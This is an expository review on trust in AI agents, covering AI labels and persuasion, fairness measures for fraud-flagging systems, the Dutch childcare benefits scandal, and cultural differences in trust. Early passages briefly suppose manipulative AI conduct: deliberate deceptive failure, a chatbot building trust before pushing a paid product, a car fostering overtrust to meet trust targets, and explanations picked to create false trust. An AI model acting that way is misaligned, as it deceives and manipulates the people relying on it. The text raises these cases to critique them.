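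Telling people only that they are dealing with an AI does much less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments for a policy. They told some that an expert AI wrote the message, told others that a human expert did, and gave the rest no author. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the label made no significant difference, although the study could not rule out a reduction of up to about 2 points compared with no label. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports mixed results, including an experiment in which people judged arguments with an AI label less persuasive, though people may rate a message lower and still change their minds. A label that names the author also does not reveal who is paying or what the agent is trying to achieve.

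Deliberate errors can be acceptable if users consent to them. With its caseworkers' agreement, an office could plant a few wrong entries each week to keep them alert, without saying which ones, and correct any they miss before a form goes out. This works for users who can refuse, but not for someone whose benefits depend on a state's system.

A designer can easily ban deceptive failure by removing deliberate failure from a planner's list of actions. This ban would not stop the robot that carries too few plates, or a chatbot that waits until it has gained someone's trust before recommending a paid product. A broader ban on misleading people for the agent's own advantage would cover both but be much harder to check. Limits on the length and speed of a chatbot's messages would be easier to check, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that such limits could do more than a label, though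 they would also slow down useful answers.

Honest methods can correct trust too. In *Adjust for Trust*, doctors accepted 26% of an AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When the AI gave reasons for its answer at low trust and reasons against it at high trust, inappropriate reliance fell by up to 38% across the study's tasks. Forced pauses also reduced overreliance, but not underreliance. Choosing which reasons to present still influences people, but they can read and assess those reasons.

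Designers can also include limits on trust in the agent's task. Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, did this for a self-driving car and tested their method with 21 people in a driving simulator. In their example, the car must visit three junctions in order, the driver's trust must never fall below 2 out of 7, and at the last junction there must be at least a 50% chance that trust is 6 or higher. A car could meet these minimum levels by encouraging overtrust. The same method could set a maximum for roads the car handles badly.

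Any such limit requires a good estimate of trust, which is hard to get from behaviour alone. *Adjust for Trust* relied on people's own ratings after every decision, and could not infer high and low trust accurately enough from their interactions with the AI. Asking people takes more of their time, but it also lets them know that the agent is tracking their trust.

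## How fairness affects trust

Designers who estimate a user's trust in an agent seldom ask the people it makes decisions about whether they trust it. Those people may care less about the agent's average accuracy than about whether it treats them as well as everyone else. For example, an agent that checks benefit claims for fraud can be right nearly all the time and still make most of its mistakes about one group of claimants.

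Researchers can check whether an agent is fair by a stated measure if they count its decisions and errors. They need a survey or an experiment to find out whether people see it as fair, and those perceptions can change even when the agent does not. People can therefore distrust a fair agent or trust an unfair one.

### Kinds of fairness

Organisational psychologists divide perceived fairness into several kinds, which *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) applies to automated decisions. Fairness of outcome concerns who gets what. Procedural fairness concerns how the decision is made: whether the rules are consistent and unbiased, the information is accurate, people have a say, and mistakes can be corrected. Fairness of treatment concerns how the decision-maker behaves towards the person. Psychologists often distinguish this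 from fairness of information, which concerns whether the person gets a thorough and understandable explanation of the decision.

People also disagree about what a fair outcome is. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021), a review of 39 studies, distinguishes equal shares, shares in proportion to contribution, and shares according to need. Food benefits are based on need, so paying every claimant the same would be unfair by that standard. A decision can also be fair in one way and unfair in another. A claimant may get the right amount after months of rude letters, or a polite, well-explained refusal based on the wrong income.

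Computer scientists usually measure fairness of outcome by comparing groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives exact definitions of the main measures. Applied to an agent that flags claims as possible fraud, they are:

- **Equal selection rates:** the agent flags the same share of each group.
- **Equal error rates:** honest people are equally likely to get a wrong flag whichever group they belong to, and the agent misses the same share of fraud in each group.
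- **Equal precision:** a flag is equally likely to be right in each group.

### A fraud check on two groups

Suppose an agent checks two groups of 1,000 claimants for fraud. In group A, 200 claimants have committed fraud, and in group B, 50 have. In each group, the agent flags 80% of those who committed fraud, and 80% of the claimants it flags have committed fraud.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
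| Fraudulent claimants | 200 | 50 |
| Honest claimants | 800 | 950 |
| Flags | 200 | 50 |
| Right flags | 160 | 40 |
| Wrong flags | 40 | 10 |
| Share of fraud caught | 80% | 80% |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of honest claimants flagged | 5% | 1.1% |

The agent has equal precision, but it is nearly five times as likely to flag an honest person in group A. Because there is more fraud in group A, the agent raises more flags there. At the same precision, more flags mean more wrong ones, and they fall on fewer honest people. Chouldechova gives the general relation:

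share of honest people flagged = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × share of fraud caught

Here p is the share of the group that has committed fraud. For group A this is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05, and for group B it is 0.053 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.011.

Every way of closing the gap makes the agent's results worse in some other way. If the agent kept its precision and flagged honest people in group A as rarely as in group B, it would catch only 34 of the 200 frauds in group A. It could instead flag 5% of honest people in both groups and still catch 80% of the fraud, but more than half of its flags in group B would be wrong, and nobody in group A would be better off. Equal selection rates would be worse still. If the agent flagged 125 people in each group, then however accurate it was, at least 75 of those flagged in group B would be honest, and it would miss at least 75 frauds in group A.

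A dispute of this kind arose in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether criminal defendants in the United States will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Chouldechova showed that these findings are compatible. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so if high-risk ratings were equally likely to be right for both groups, the groups' error rates had to differ.

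### Why the measures conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three fairness conditions. First, the scores should be accurate probabilities within each group, so that 30% of the people in the group with a score of 30% have committed fraud. Second, the average score of honest people should be the same in both groups. Third, the average score of people who have committed fraud should also be the same in both groups. A system can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if fraud is equally common in both groups.

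The numbers in the example show why. Let x be the average score of honest people and y the average score of fraudulent people, and suppose that both are the same in the two groups. If the scores mean what they say, they add up to the number of frauds in each group:

Group A: 800x + 200y = 200, so 4x + y = 1

Group B: 950x + 50y = 50, so 19x + y = 1

Both equations hold only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means that the agent knows exactly who is honest.

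Even coming close to meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates of fraud across groups. The proof also applies to scores that human officials assign. An office therefore has to decide which kind of unfairness matters most for the decision, and a claimant who prefers another measure can still object.

All of this assumes that the office knows who has committed fraud, but it knows only about the fraud it has found. Suppose that each group really contains 200 frauds, but the office has investigated group B so rarely that it has recorded only 50 there. The table could look the same, with the 150 undetected frauds in group B counted as honest people. The agent would then seem equally precise for both groups while repeating the office's habit of rarely investigating group B.

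### When distrust is justified

A caseworker should trust the agent's flags equally for both groups, because four out of five are right in each. An honest claimant wants to know how likely the agent is to wrongly flag her, and that chance is one in 20 in group A and one in 95 in group B. Over five yearly checks, if the errors are independent, 23% of honest people in group A would get at least one wrong flag, compared with 5% in group B.

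Lower trust in group A can therefore be well calibrated, because it matches what the agent is likely to do to people in that group. A publicity campaign that raised their trust to group B's level would create overtrust. This doesn't justify every degree of distrust, since honest people in group A still pass 19 checks out of 20. But they can reasonably accept more risk when a flag leads to a short phone call than when it costs them a month's food money.

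### Human and automated decisions

People judge fairness by much more than error rates. Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, had 228 Americans each read one of four descriptions of a decision at work, made by either a manager or an algorithm. They rated the decision from 1 to 7 for fairness and for trust.

| Decision | Fairness, manager | Fairness, algorithm | Trust, manager | Trust, algorithm |
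|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning maintenance work | 6.21 | 5.90 | 5.33 | 5.52 |
| Scheduling shifts in a café | 3.96 | 3.61 | 3.66 | 3.29 |
| Choosing job applicants | 5.78 | 4.20 | 5.37 | 3.55 |
| Evaluating call-centre staff | 6.11 | 3.39 | 5.00 | 2.48 |

Ratings of the manager and the algorithm differed significantly only when the task was to assess job applicants or call-centre staff. Many participants thought an algorithm could not judge character or tone of voice, although Lee had expected people to find algorithms fairer at these tasks because algorithms are impartial. The café schedule got low ratings whether a manager or an algorithm made it, because the worker in the description had only a few hours' notice.

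Ratings of fairness and trust mostly moved together in Lee's experiment, but this does not prove that fairness produced trust. Lee varied who made the decision, and the participants may have formed one general impression that affected both ratings. The experiment also dates from 2016, and some people may have since changed their minds about whether software can judge tone of voice.

Later research does not show that people generally find algorithms unfair. Starke and colleagues found 14 studies comparing human and automated decisions, with conflicting results. In one survey, 54% of people expected AI to make the fairer decision and 33% expected a human to. In an American experiment on policing, black participants rated automated decisions as fairer than human ones, but only when few of the human decision-makers were black. A claimant who expects prejudice from officials may find an agent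 more trustworthy.

### From fairness to trust

There is less evidence that perceived fairness itself changes trust than the number of studies on fairness would suggest. In their review, Starke and colleagues cite several analyses by Donghee Shin and co-authors in which perceived fairness increased trust in an algorithm's recommendations, but also a study of loan decisions that found no correlation between perceived fairness and trust. Nearly all the studies in the review come from Western democracies, and they measure perceived fairness in many different ways.

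A more direct test is to change how fair a system actually is. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers varied the fairness of an algorithm that shortlisted job applicants. Participants noticed the difference, and were more sensitive to changes when fairness was already high. Those who saw the algorithm as fairer also trusted it more. However, participants could see how the algorithm treated different applicants, unlike someone who receives a single refusal.

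Unfair treatment is easier to notice in conversation. A 2025 paper by Petzel and Sowerby, cited in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026), reports that prejudiced exchanges with language models make members of stigmatised groups see the models as less trustworthy and feel less willing to use them. A chatbot could therefore lose the trust of the people it insults even if it makes no factual errors.

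Trust can also affect perceived fairness. *Explaining Models* (2019) found that people who already trusted machine learning to make fair decisions became more confident that a prediction was fair after a general explanation of the system. A survey that measures trust and perceived fairness at the same time cannot separate this effect from the effect of fairness on trust.

### The effect of winning or losing

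People tend to rate decisions in their own favour as fairer. Starke and colleagues found this in two studies, though in one the effect appeared only among less educated participants. In another experiment, people found an algorithm less fair the further its result was from what they had predicted.

This makes it harder to use claimants' opinions to test fairness. An agent that approved almost every claim would probably seem fair, even to people who got less than they were due. And if group A rated the agent poorly, the office might dismiss the rating as complaints from people who got a bad result. It would be better to compare people with the same result, such as honest claimants in each group who passed the check. If those in group A still rated the agent as less fair, their own result could not be the reason.

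Even people with nothing to gain do not always want equal results. In Tong, Jung and colleagues' *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), 85 people rated imaginary systems that detect cancer in patients of two races. When they knew nothing about differences between the groups, they preferred systems that were equally accurate for both. But when they learned that separate systems for each race differed in accuracy, they tended to rate a joint system as fairer if it kept that difference.

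That preference is hard to defend, because one of the alternatives raised everyone to the accuracy of the better-served group. Choosing the unequal system instead makes patients of one race worse off and helps nobody. The choice would be easier to defend if participants doubted that the better system was possible. Many participants came from a university's engineering department or from data science groups, so their answers may be a poor guide to what patients would accept. The study also did not measure trust.

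### Explanations and appeals

An office that has to refuse someone can still explain the decision and allow an appeal. Yurrita and colleagues tested both with 267 people, who read that a bank had refused a loan to a customer called Kim. The descriptions varied in whether the bank explained the refusal, whether a human expert oversaw the algorithm, whether Kim could appeal, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. Everyone read about a refusal, so differences in the loan decision could not distort the comparison.

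Explanations clearly made the bank's information seem fairer, and a right to appeal clearly made its procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness, so keeping a human involved may not reassure claimants as some offices hope. In a further exploratory analysis, oversight made the process seem slightly less consistent and more biased. Procedural fairness predicted overall fairness more strongly than the fairness of the information did.

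The appeal did not make people feel that Kim had a real say. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for having a voice was −1.84 without an appeal and rose only to −0.81 or −0.65 with one, depending on the type of appeal. No one in the experiment appealed, so a process that never overturned a decision could have received the same ratings. Yurrita and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which none of the appeal designs improved perceived fairness.

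A good explanation may make a system look less fair. Starke and colleagues describe an experiment in which explanations lowered perceived fairness when they showed people that a division was unequal and raised it when they showed that it was equal. An office that judges explanations by whether they reduce complaints would be tempted to remove the ones that reveal a problem.

### Looking fair without deciding better

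Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, show that an explanation can change how people rely on an AI without making their decisions more accurate. Participants read short biographies and, with a recommendation from an AI, decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. The AI's mistakes followed stereotypes, so it tended to label men as professors and women as teachers. Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw the words that had most influenced the AI, which were either relevant to the job or associated with gender. The recommendations were the same in every case.

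People who saw job-related words rated the AI's fairness 3.53 out of 5 on average, while those who saw gendered words rated it 2.54. Those who thought the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those who thought it most fair. But they overrode right and wrong recommendations alike, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups, ranging from 57% to 59%.

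The explanations changed how evenly errors fell on women and men. Without an explanation, people mislabelled female professors as teachers about 19 percentage points more often than they did male professors. Explanations based on gendered words cut this gap to about 10 points because they led people to override the AI in ways that went against the stereotype. Explanations based on job-related words made the AI look fairer but widened the gap in people's final decisions.

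Schoeffer and colleagues measured reliance, not trust, so their experiment does not establish that people's trust rose. A company could still use the finding to mislead people by showing them only explanations that leave out sensitive features. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports De-Arteaga's concern that explanations can "build a false sense of trust". A claimant who learns that a fraud check does not use nationality should still ask how often it wrongly flags people of each nationality, because the system can pick up much the same information from other details.

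People are also willing to accept a system's use of sensitive information when they see a reason for it. In a study that Starke and colleagues review, participants generally disliked the use of race and gender in decisions about whether to hold defendants before trial. Support rose substantially once they learned that using this information could lead to better outcomes for minority groups. Leaving out such features is easy to understand, but it doesn't guarantee equal error rates or equal precision.

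Explanations may work better if they show people how biased an AI is towards an ethnic group instead of which words or facts it used. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of bias on 48 people without legal training, who decided whether to grant parole to invented prisoners. Each person decided alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers gave every ethnic group and both sexes the same criminal histories, so they could attribute differences in treatment to the participants.

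People's decisions showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias with the charts than when they decided alone. But the AI's recommendations were already balanced, so following them would have helped without any chart. Adding the charts to the recommendations improved fairness only marginally, and the bias figures came from a random number generator. The experiment therefore suggests that a reminder about bias can make people decide more fairly, but not that people can use a true figure to tell which recommendations to reject.

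### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Participants in these experiments could forget about Kim or the prisoners once they closed the survey, but parents in the Dutch childcare benefit scandal had to live with its effects. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) describes how the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019. It stopped their childcare benefit and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes because of very small mistakes. People lost their homes and marriages broke up. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, though this figure does not show how many removals the tax office's demands caused.

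The tax office used an algorithm to flag claims that might be wrong or fraudulent. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* reports that nationality was one of its risk factors. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory because people could get higher risk scores for not having Dutch citizenship. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that most of the falsely accused families had low incomes and that ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately.

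*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) points out that the scandal involved the tax office's whole way of working, not only its algorithm. Group measures of fairness overlook this because they cover only whom the algorithm flags, not what happens to those people afterwards. An algorithm with equal error rates for every nationality would still have sent honest parents to an office that demanded full repayment for a small mistake. This outcome was out of proportion and parents had little chance to correct it for years, so it would have been unfair even if every group had been equally likely to suffer it.

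Simple algorithms can also produce such unfairness. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines a set of rules that the Dutch student finance agency used from 2012 to 2023 to check for undue grants. The rules contributed to indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background, and the government apologised in 2024. The audit tested whether groups were selected for checks at equal rates, which shows who bears the burden of checks but not whether the checks were justified. Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports that the data protection authority, in its annual report for 2023, warned that "very little has changed" since a parliamentary inquiry into the benefits scandal.

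The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The parents' low trust in the tax office was well calibrated, but the scandal's effect on everyone else's trust in the state is harder to measure. In a survey reported by Curaçao Chronicle, the share of Dutch people who gave the government a passing grade fell from two thirds in October 2020 to 46% in April 2021. People who had lost confidence often mentioned the scandal, but also the stalled talks on forming a new government.

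The pandemic is another likely cause. Van der Heijden and Oberman's *A longitudinal study of decreased trust during the corona pandemic* reports that trust in the government fell from 69% to 29% within a year and a half of the pandemic's start. Otjes's *The Dutch government has been rocked by scandal* found that the outcry had not reduced people's faith in Mark Rutte as a leader, although he was the prime minister who resigned. More recent figures also don't show particular distrust of the officials who administer benefits. Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in politicians and parliament in 2025 at lowest level since 2012* reports that 21% of people trusted politicians in 2025, while 47% trusted civil servants, about the same as the year before.

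Compensation created further unfairness. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). Each received €30,000 or more, which the ministry will not reclaim. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, which helped delay support for the real victims. The number of people compensated is therefore a poor guide to the number the tax office wronged, which VU Amsterdam's *Restoring public trust in the Dutch Tax Administration* puts at about 26,000.

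### Adding fairness to the model of trust

Mayer and colleagues' model of ability, benevolence and integrity could cover much of this without a new category. A claimant's judgement of ability could concern how accurate the agent is for people like her, rather than on average. Consistent rules and a working appeals process fit under integrity, since most claimants would accept them as principles. Respectful treatment is evidence of benevolence, although polite wording from a chatbot is weak evidence because it takes the operator little effort.

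Comparison with other people fits less easily into the three judgements. A claimant in group B may find the agent accurate and polite in her own case, yet think less of it when she learns how often it accuses honest people in group A. A fourth judgement, of how the agent treats others compared with her, would represent this directly. It could instead be counted as part of integrity, but then a low score could mean either that the agent breaks its rules and needs repair, or that it follows rules that burden one group and needs different ones.

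Researchers could test whether the model needs the fourth judgement by telling some people in group B about the error rate in group A, then measuring their trust and all four judgements. If the information lowered trust no more than the changes in their judgements of ability, benevolence and integrity would predict, the model would not need the fourth judgement.

The model would also have to record the person's own result, because a favourable decision makes an agent seem fairer. Without a measure of actual fairness, it could not distinguish a fair agent from one that only looks fair. The office should choose a measure that reflects the harm the agent can cause. For a fraud check that can stop someone's food money, the share of honest people flagged in each group is a better measure than precision alone.

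The last step of the model, from trust to taking a risk, also needs changing, because a decision subject bears the risk whether or not she trusts the agent. Her trust may instead affect whether she complains, appeals or gives up a claim. In a survey on automated university admissions that Starke and colleagues review, students who saw the procedure as fairer were less likely to intend to protest or leave. A person on food benefits may not be able to leave, so if she does not complain, she may find the agent fair or may have stopped expecting anyone to listen.

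## How culture affects trust

Most experiments on how people judge an agent's fairness and most research on trust in AI were done in Western democracies. A model based on this work may describe Americans and Europeans better than it describes other people. Culture here means the values, habits and expectations that people learn from the groups they live in. It can enter a model of trust in three ways.

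Suppose people rate an agent's accuracy and warmth from 0 to 10, and a model uses the ratings to predict their trust from 0 to 100:

trust = b + 5 × accuracy + w × warmth

Culture can change b, the level of trust people start from before they have any evidence about the agent, and w, the weight they give to a cue. It can also change what people regard as trustworthy conduct, which the formula does not include. For example, if an agent discusses a claimant's application with her adult son, one claimant may find this considerate and another may call it a breach of confidence, even though they agree about what the agent did.

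Comparing average trust across countries does not show whether people differ in their starting level of trust or in the weight they give to an agent's warmth. Suppose trust = b + 5 × accuracy + w × warmth, where b is the starting level and w is the weight on warmth. In one country b is 20 and w is 1, while in another b is 10 and w is 3. An agent that scores 8 for accuracy and 5 for warmth gets a trust score of 65 in both. If its designers raise its warmth to 9, trust rises to 69 in the first country and 77 in the second. To find the weights, researchers have to vary the agent's qualities within each country and measure how much trust changes.

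### National averages and individual people

The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede compared questionnaires that IBM employees in dozens of countries had filled in around 1970. In *Culture's Consequences* (1980), he gave each country a score on four dimensions:

- **Power distance:** how far people with little power accept that others have more.
- **Individualism:** how far people look after themselves and their close family, rather than belonging to a larger group that protects them and expects loyalty.
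- **Masculinity:** how far a society values competition and achievement over care and quality of life.
- **Uncertainty avoidance:** how uneasy people are with unfamiliar or ambiguous situations.

Hofstede later added long-term orientation and indulgence to his cultural dimensions. Researchers who study AI use countries' scores on these dimensions to make predictions. *Cultural Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Cummings-Koether, Durner and colleagues, 2025) brings some of these predictions together. For example, people in countries with high uncertainty avoidance should prefer predictable, rule-based systems, and the opinions of others should matter more in collectivist countries. The paper's own pilot study had only 21 participants, too few to test these predictions.

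The Japanese social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi asked why people expect others to behave well. He defined trust as an expectation of goodwill from someone who could take advantage of you. Assurance, in his sense, is an expectation that someone will behave well because cheating would leave them worse off, as it would in a stable relationship. This sense of "assurance" is different from the one used for audits and standards. Baier's customers have assurance but not trust, because they rely on security guards to deter the poisoner.

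Yamagishi and Yamagishi (1994), in *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan*, found that Americans reported more trust in people in general than Japanese respondents did. Yamagishi's explanation is that lasting ties at work and among neighbours keep people honest in Japan, so they have less need to trust strangers. This fits an experiment he published in 1988, in which Japanese participants contributed less to their group than Americans did when nobody could punish free riders. Someone with high general trust may give an unfamiliar agent the benefit of the doubt, while someone who looks for assurance will want to know what its operator stands to lose if the agent misleads her.

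Both theories rely on country averages, which are a poor guide to any one person, and Hofstede himself warned against applying country scores to individuals. Critics such as Brendan McSweeney have also doubted that the employees of one company can represent a nation. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed answers from more than 41,000 adults in 29 countries about AI and jobs, driverless cars and robotic surgery, and found that differences between countries accounted for only 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes.

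For example, suppose two equally large countries have average trust of 60 and 50, with a standard deviation of 20 in each. The variance between the countries is 25 and the variance within them is 400, so the difference between countries accounts for 25 ÷ 425, or about 6%, of the total. If trust is normally distributed in each country, a randomly chosen person from the first will be more trusting than one from the second only 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the averages were equal.

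Even when country explains only a small share of the variation in people's attitudes, the countries at either extreme can differ widely. About 43% of Finns worried that AI would take over many jobs, compared with 82% of people in the Philippines. Such differences are useful to a government planning a public information campaign, but much less useful to an agent dealing with an individual.

### Automation in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey

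Shih-Yi Chien and colleagues tested whether people in different countries respond to automation in the same way. They chose the United States, Taiwan and Turkey to represent dignity, face and honour cultures respectively, three types described by the psychologists Angela Leung and Dov Cohen. In a dignity culture, people consider a person's worth inherent. In a face culture, a person's worth depends on the respect of others within a stable hierarchy. In an honour culture, people have to claim and defend their worth.

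*The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation* (2018) reports an experiment in which people in three countries supervised simulated unmanned vehicles with the help of an automatic target detector. The detector's reliability and people's workload were varied. Both had broadly similar effects on trust in all three countries, but initial trust differed between countries, and some of the effects were stronger in one country than in another. Culture seems to have changed the starting level of trust and how strongly each factor affected it, but not the general form of the model. A model like Guo and Yang's could represent these differences without new equations, because it already estimates a starting level and separate weights for successes and failures for each person.

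*Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use* (2020) describes an experiment in which 120 people from each country used three versions of an automatic route planner. One version highlighted a conflict on a vehicle's path and left the person to find a new route. Another asked for permission to change the route without showing the conflict, and the third showed the conflict and asked for permission. Chien and colleagues proposed that people decide whether to use automation mainly from what they can see of its reasons, and rely on trust when they cannot see enough. The results fitted this account. If it is right, cultural differences in trust should matter most when an agent explains little of its reasoning.

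The experiments used only one country to represent each type of culture. Americans and Turks, for example, also differ in language, schooling and experience with automation, so the experiments give stronger evidence that the three groups differ than that dignity, face and honour explain the differences.

### A more human chatbot in ten countries

The trust game in which people gave no extra points to a chatbot with a more human manner was part of a larger project by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, who ran two experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries and published the results in December 2025. In the first experiment, 1,100 people chatted with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for about four minutes in their own language, then rated it on a five-point scale from machine-like to humanlike. The average rating was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across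 the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

Three quarters of participants rated the chatbot as conscious when the questionnaire asked about it. But when they described in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, while 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation. The high ratings for consciousness may therefore be due more to the question being asked than to a belief people already held before the chat.

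The second experiment, with 2,400 people in six of the countries, used a two-by-two design, in which researchers switched two chatbot features on or off separately to make four versions. The first feature, human design, included a name, a human emoji, informal language and varying response times. The second, sociability, included warmth, empathy, follow-up questions and a style that adapted to the user. Compared with a chatbot that had neither, human design alone raised the humanlike rating by 0.20 points, sociability alone by 0.18, and both together by 0.39. The combined rise is almost exactly the sum of the separate ones, so neither feature seems to have strengthened the other's effect.

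None of this changed people's ratings of the chatbot's competence or intelligence, which may be why they did not send it more points overall. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that a humanlike manner increases trust only when people also think the agent is capable and shares their goals.

Reported trust moved in opposite directions in Brazil and Japan. Brazilians who met more humanlike versions of the AI said they trusted it more, were keener to use it again and were more inclined to see it as a friend. Japanese participants who met the version with a humanlike design but a factual manner reported less of all three. If this is right, the same cue raises trust in one country and lowers it in the other, so no single model with fixed weights could describe both.

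The country results are exploratory. Each country had only about 100 people per condition, so the study could reliably detect only fairly large effects (a Cohen's d of at least 0.40). The researchers also estimated three effects on six outcomes in each of six countries, 108 in all. At the usual 5% threshold, about five of these would look significant by chance even if the chatbot's manner had no effect. The most humanlike version of the chatbot did not clearly seem more human to people in Japan, Egypt or India, which makes it harder to say what the Japanese participants were reacting to.

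The cultural explanation can also fit opposite results. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues first mention that Japanese traditions of attributing spirit to objects might make people in Japan more open to humanlike machines. After finding the opposite, they suggest that familiarity with such machines may have made Japanese users quicker to notice inauthenticity. Either could be true, but the cultural explanation needs a new experiment that could prove it wrong.

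### Chatbots for emotional support

Talking to a chatbot about loneliness carries more risk of harm than talking to one about food. In November 2025, researchers surveyed 4,641 people in seven countries about using chatbots for emotional support. In *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) analysed the 1,343 who had done so, to see which judgements of the chatbot were associated with trust in each region. The table gives the weight of each judgement. A weight of 0.30 means, roughly, that people who rated the chatbot one point higher on a quality trusted it 0.30 points more, if their other judgements were the same. An asterisk marks weights that did not differ significantly from zero.

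| Judgement of the chatbot | UK and US | Italy and Spain | France, Germany and Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seems human | 0.30 | 0.04* | 0.14 |
| Adapts to the user | 0.12* | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Protects privacy | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Seems biased | −0.04* | −0.33 | 0.03* |

Human-likeness mattered most to trust in the English-speaking countries, while adapting to the user mattered more in continental Europe. Bias damaged trust only in Italy and Spain. Trust predicted how often people used a chatbot much less strongly in Italy and Spain (0.21) than in France, Germany and the Netherlands (0.59), so use is a less reliable sign of trust in Italy and Spain.

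Age could explain part of the difference between regions in the weight given to human-likeness. Across the whole sample, human-likeness had almost no weight for people aged 45 or over (0.03), compared with about 0.2 for younger users. In Britain and the United States, 18% of users were 45 or over, compared with 42% in Italy and Spain and 38% in the other three countries. The comparison between regions did not adjust for age.

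The explanations from Hofstede's dimensions are not convincing either. British and American culture scores low on uncertainty avoidance, which might suggest less concern about privacy, yet privacy had more weight there than in the other cultures studied. Amat-Lefort and colleagues suggest that people without a law comparable to the EU's data protection regulation have to judge privacy for themselves. That could explain the American answers, but the UK kept its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU.

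*From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same survey, compares levels instead of weights. The share of people who had used a chatbot for emotional support ranged from 20% in France to 59% in the UK. British and American users were the most positive and Dutch users the least, even after the researchers allowed for differences such as age, education and social status. The Netherlands scores about as high on individualism as the UK and the US, so individualism cannot explain this difference. Country accounted for about 6% of the variation in a combined score for trust and privacy, close to the figure for the 29 countries.

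### What people expect a machine to do

The third way culture affects trust is through different standards of conduct. The best-known evidence for this comes from an online game about self-driving cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Players saw a car whose brakes had failed and chose who should die, for example its passengers or pedestrians, or one of two groups of pedestrians. The groups differed in size, age, sex, social status and whether they were crossing legally.

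Most participants everywhere preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but the preference for the young was weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian countries. Participants in countries with a weak rule of law were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally, and those in countries with greater economic inequality more strongly preferred to save people of high status.

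If a self-driving car followed one country's average moral preferences, people in other countries might judge its integrity differently even if everyone agreed about its skill. Mayer and colleagues' model can represent this difference because it defines integrity in terms of the truster's own principles. A model based only on the car's crash record would leave the difference out.

The game is a seriously flawed measure of what people expect. Its players were volunteers who found it online, and many were young men. They had to choose between two certain deaths, whereas a real car could seldom predict who would die or identify their jobs. They also had no option to treat people equally. When Bigman and Gray (2020) added one in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, most participants wanted the car to ignore characteristics such as sex and social status. Some of the differences between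 countries may therefore reflect how people break a tie when they would rather not choose. The game also did not measure whether people would trust the car.

### How far countries differ now

*AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that trust in AI varies widely across the 37 countries in Gallup's latest survey. People reported more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of them (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Gallup also found high levels of worry in several rich Western countries, including the Netherlands, Canada and the UK.

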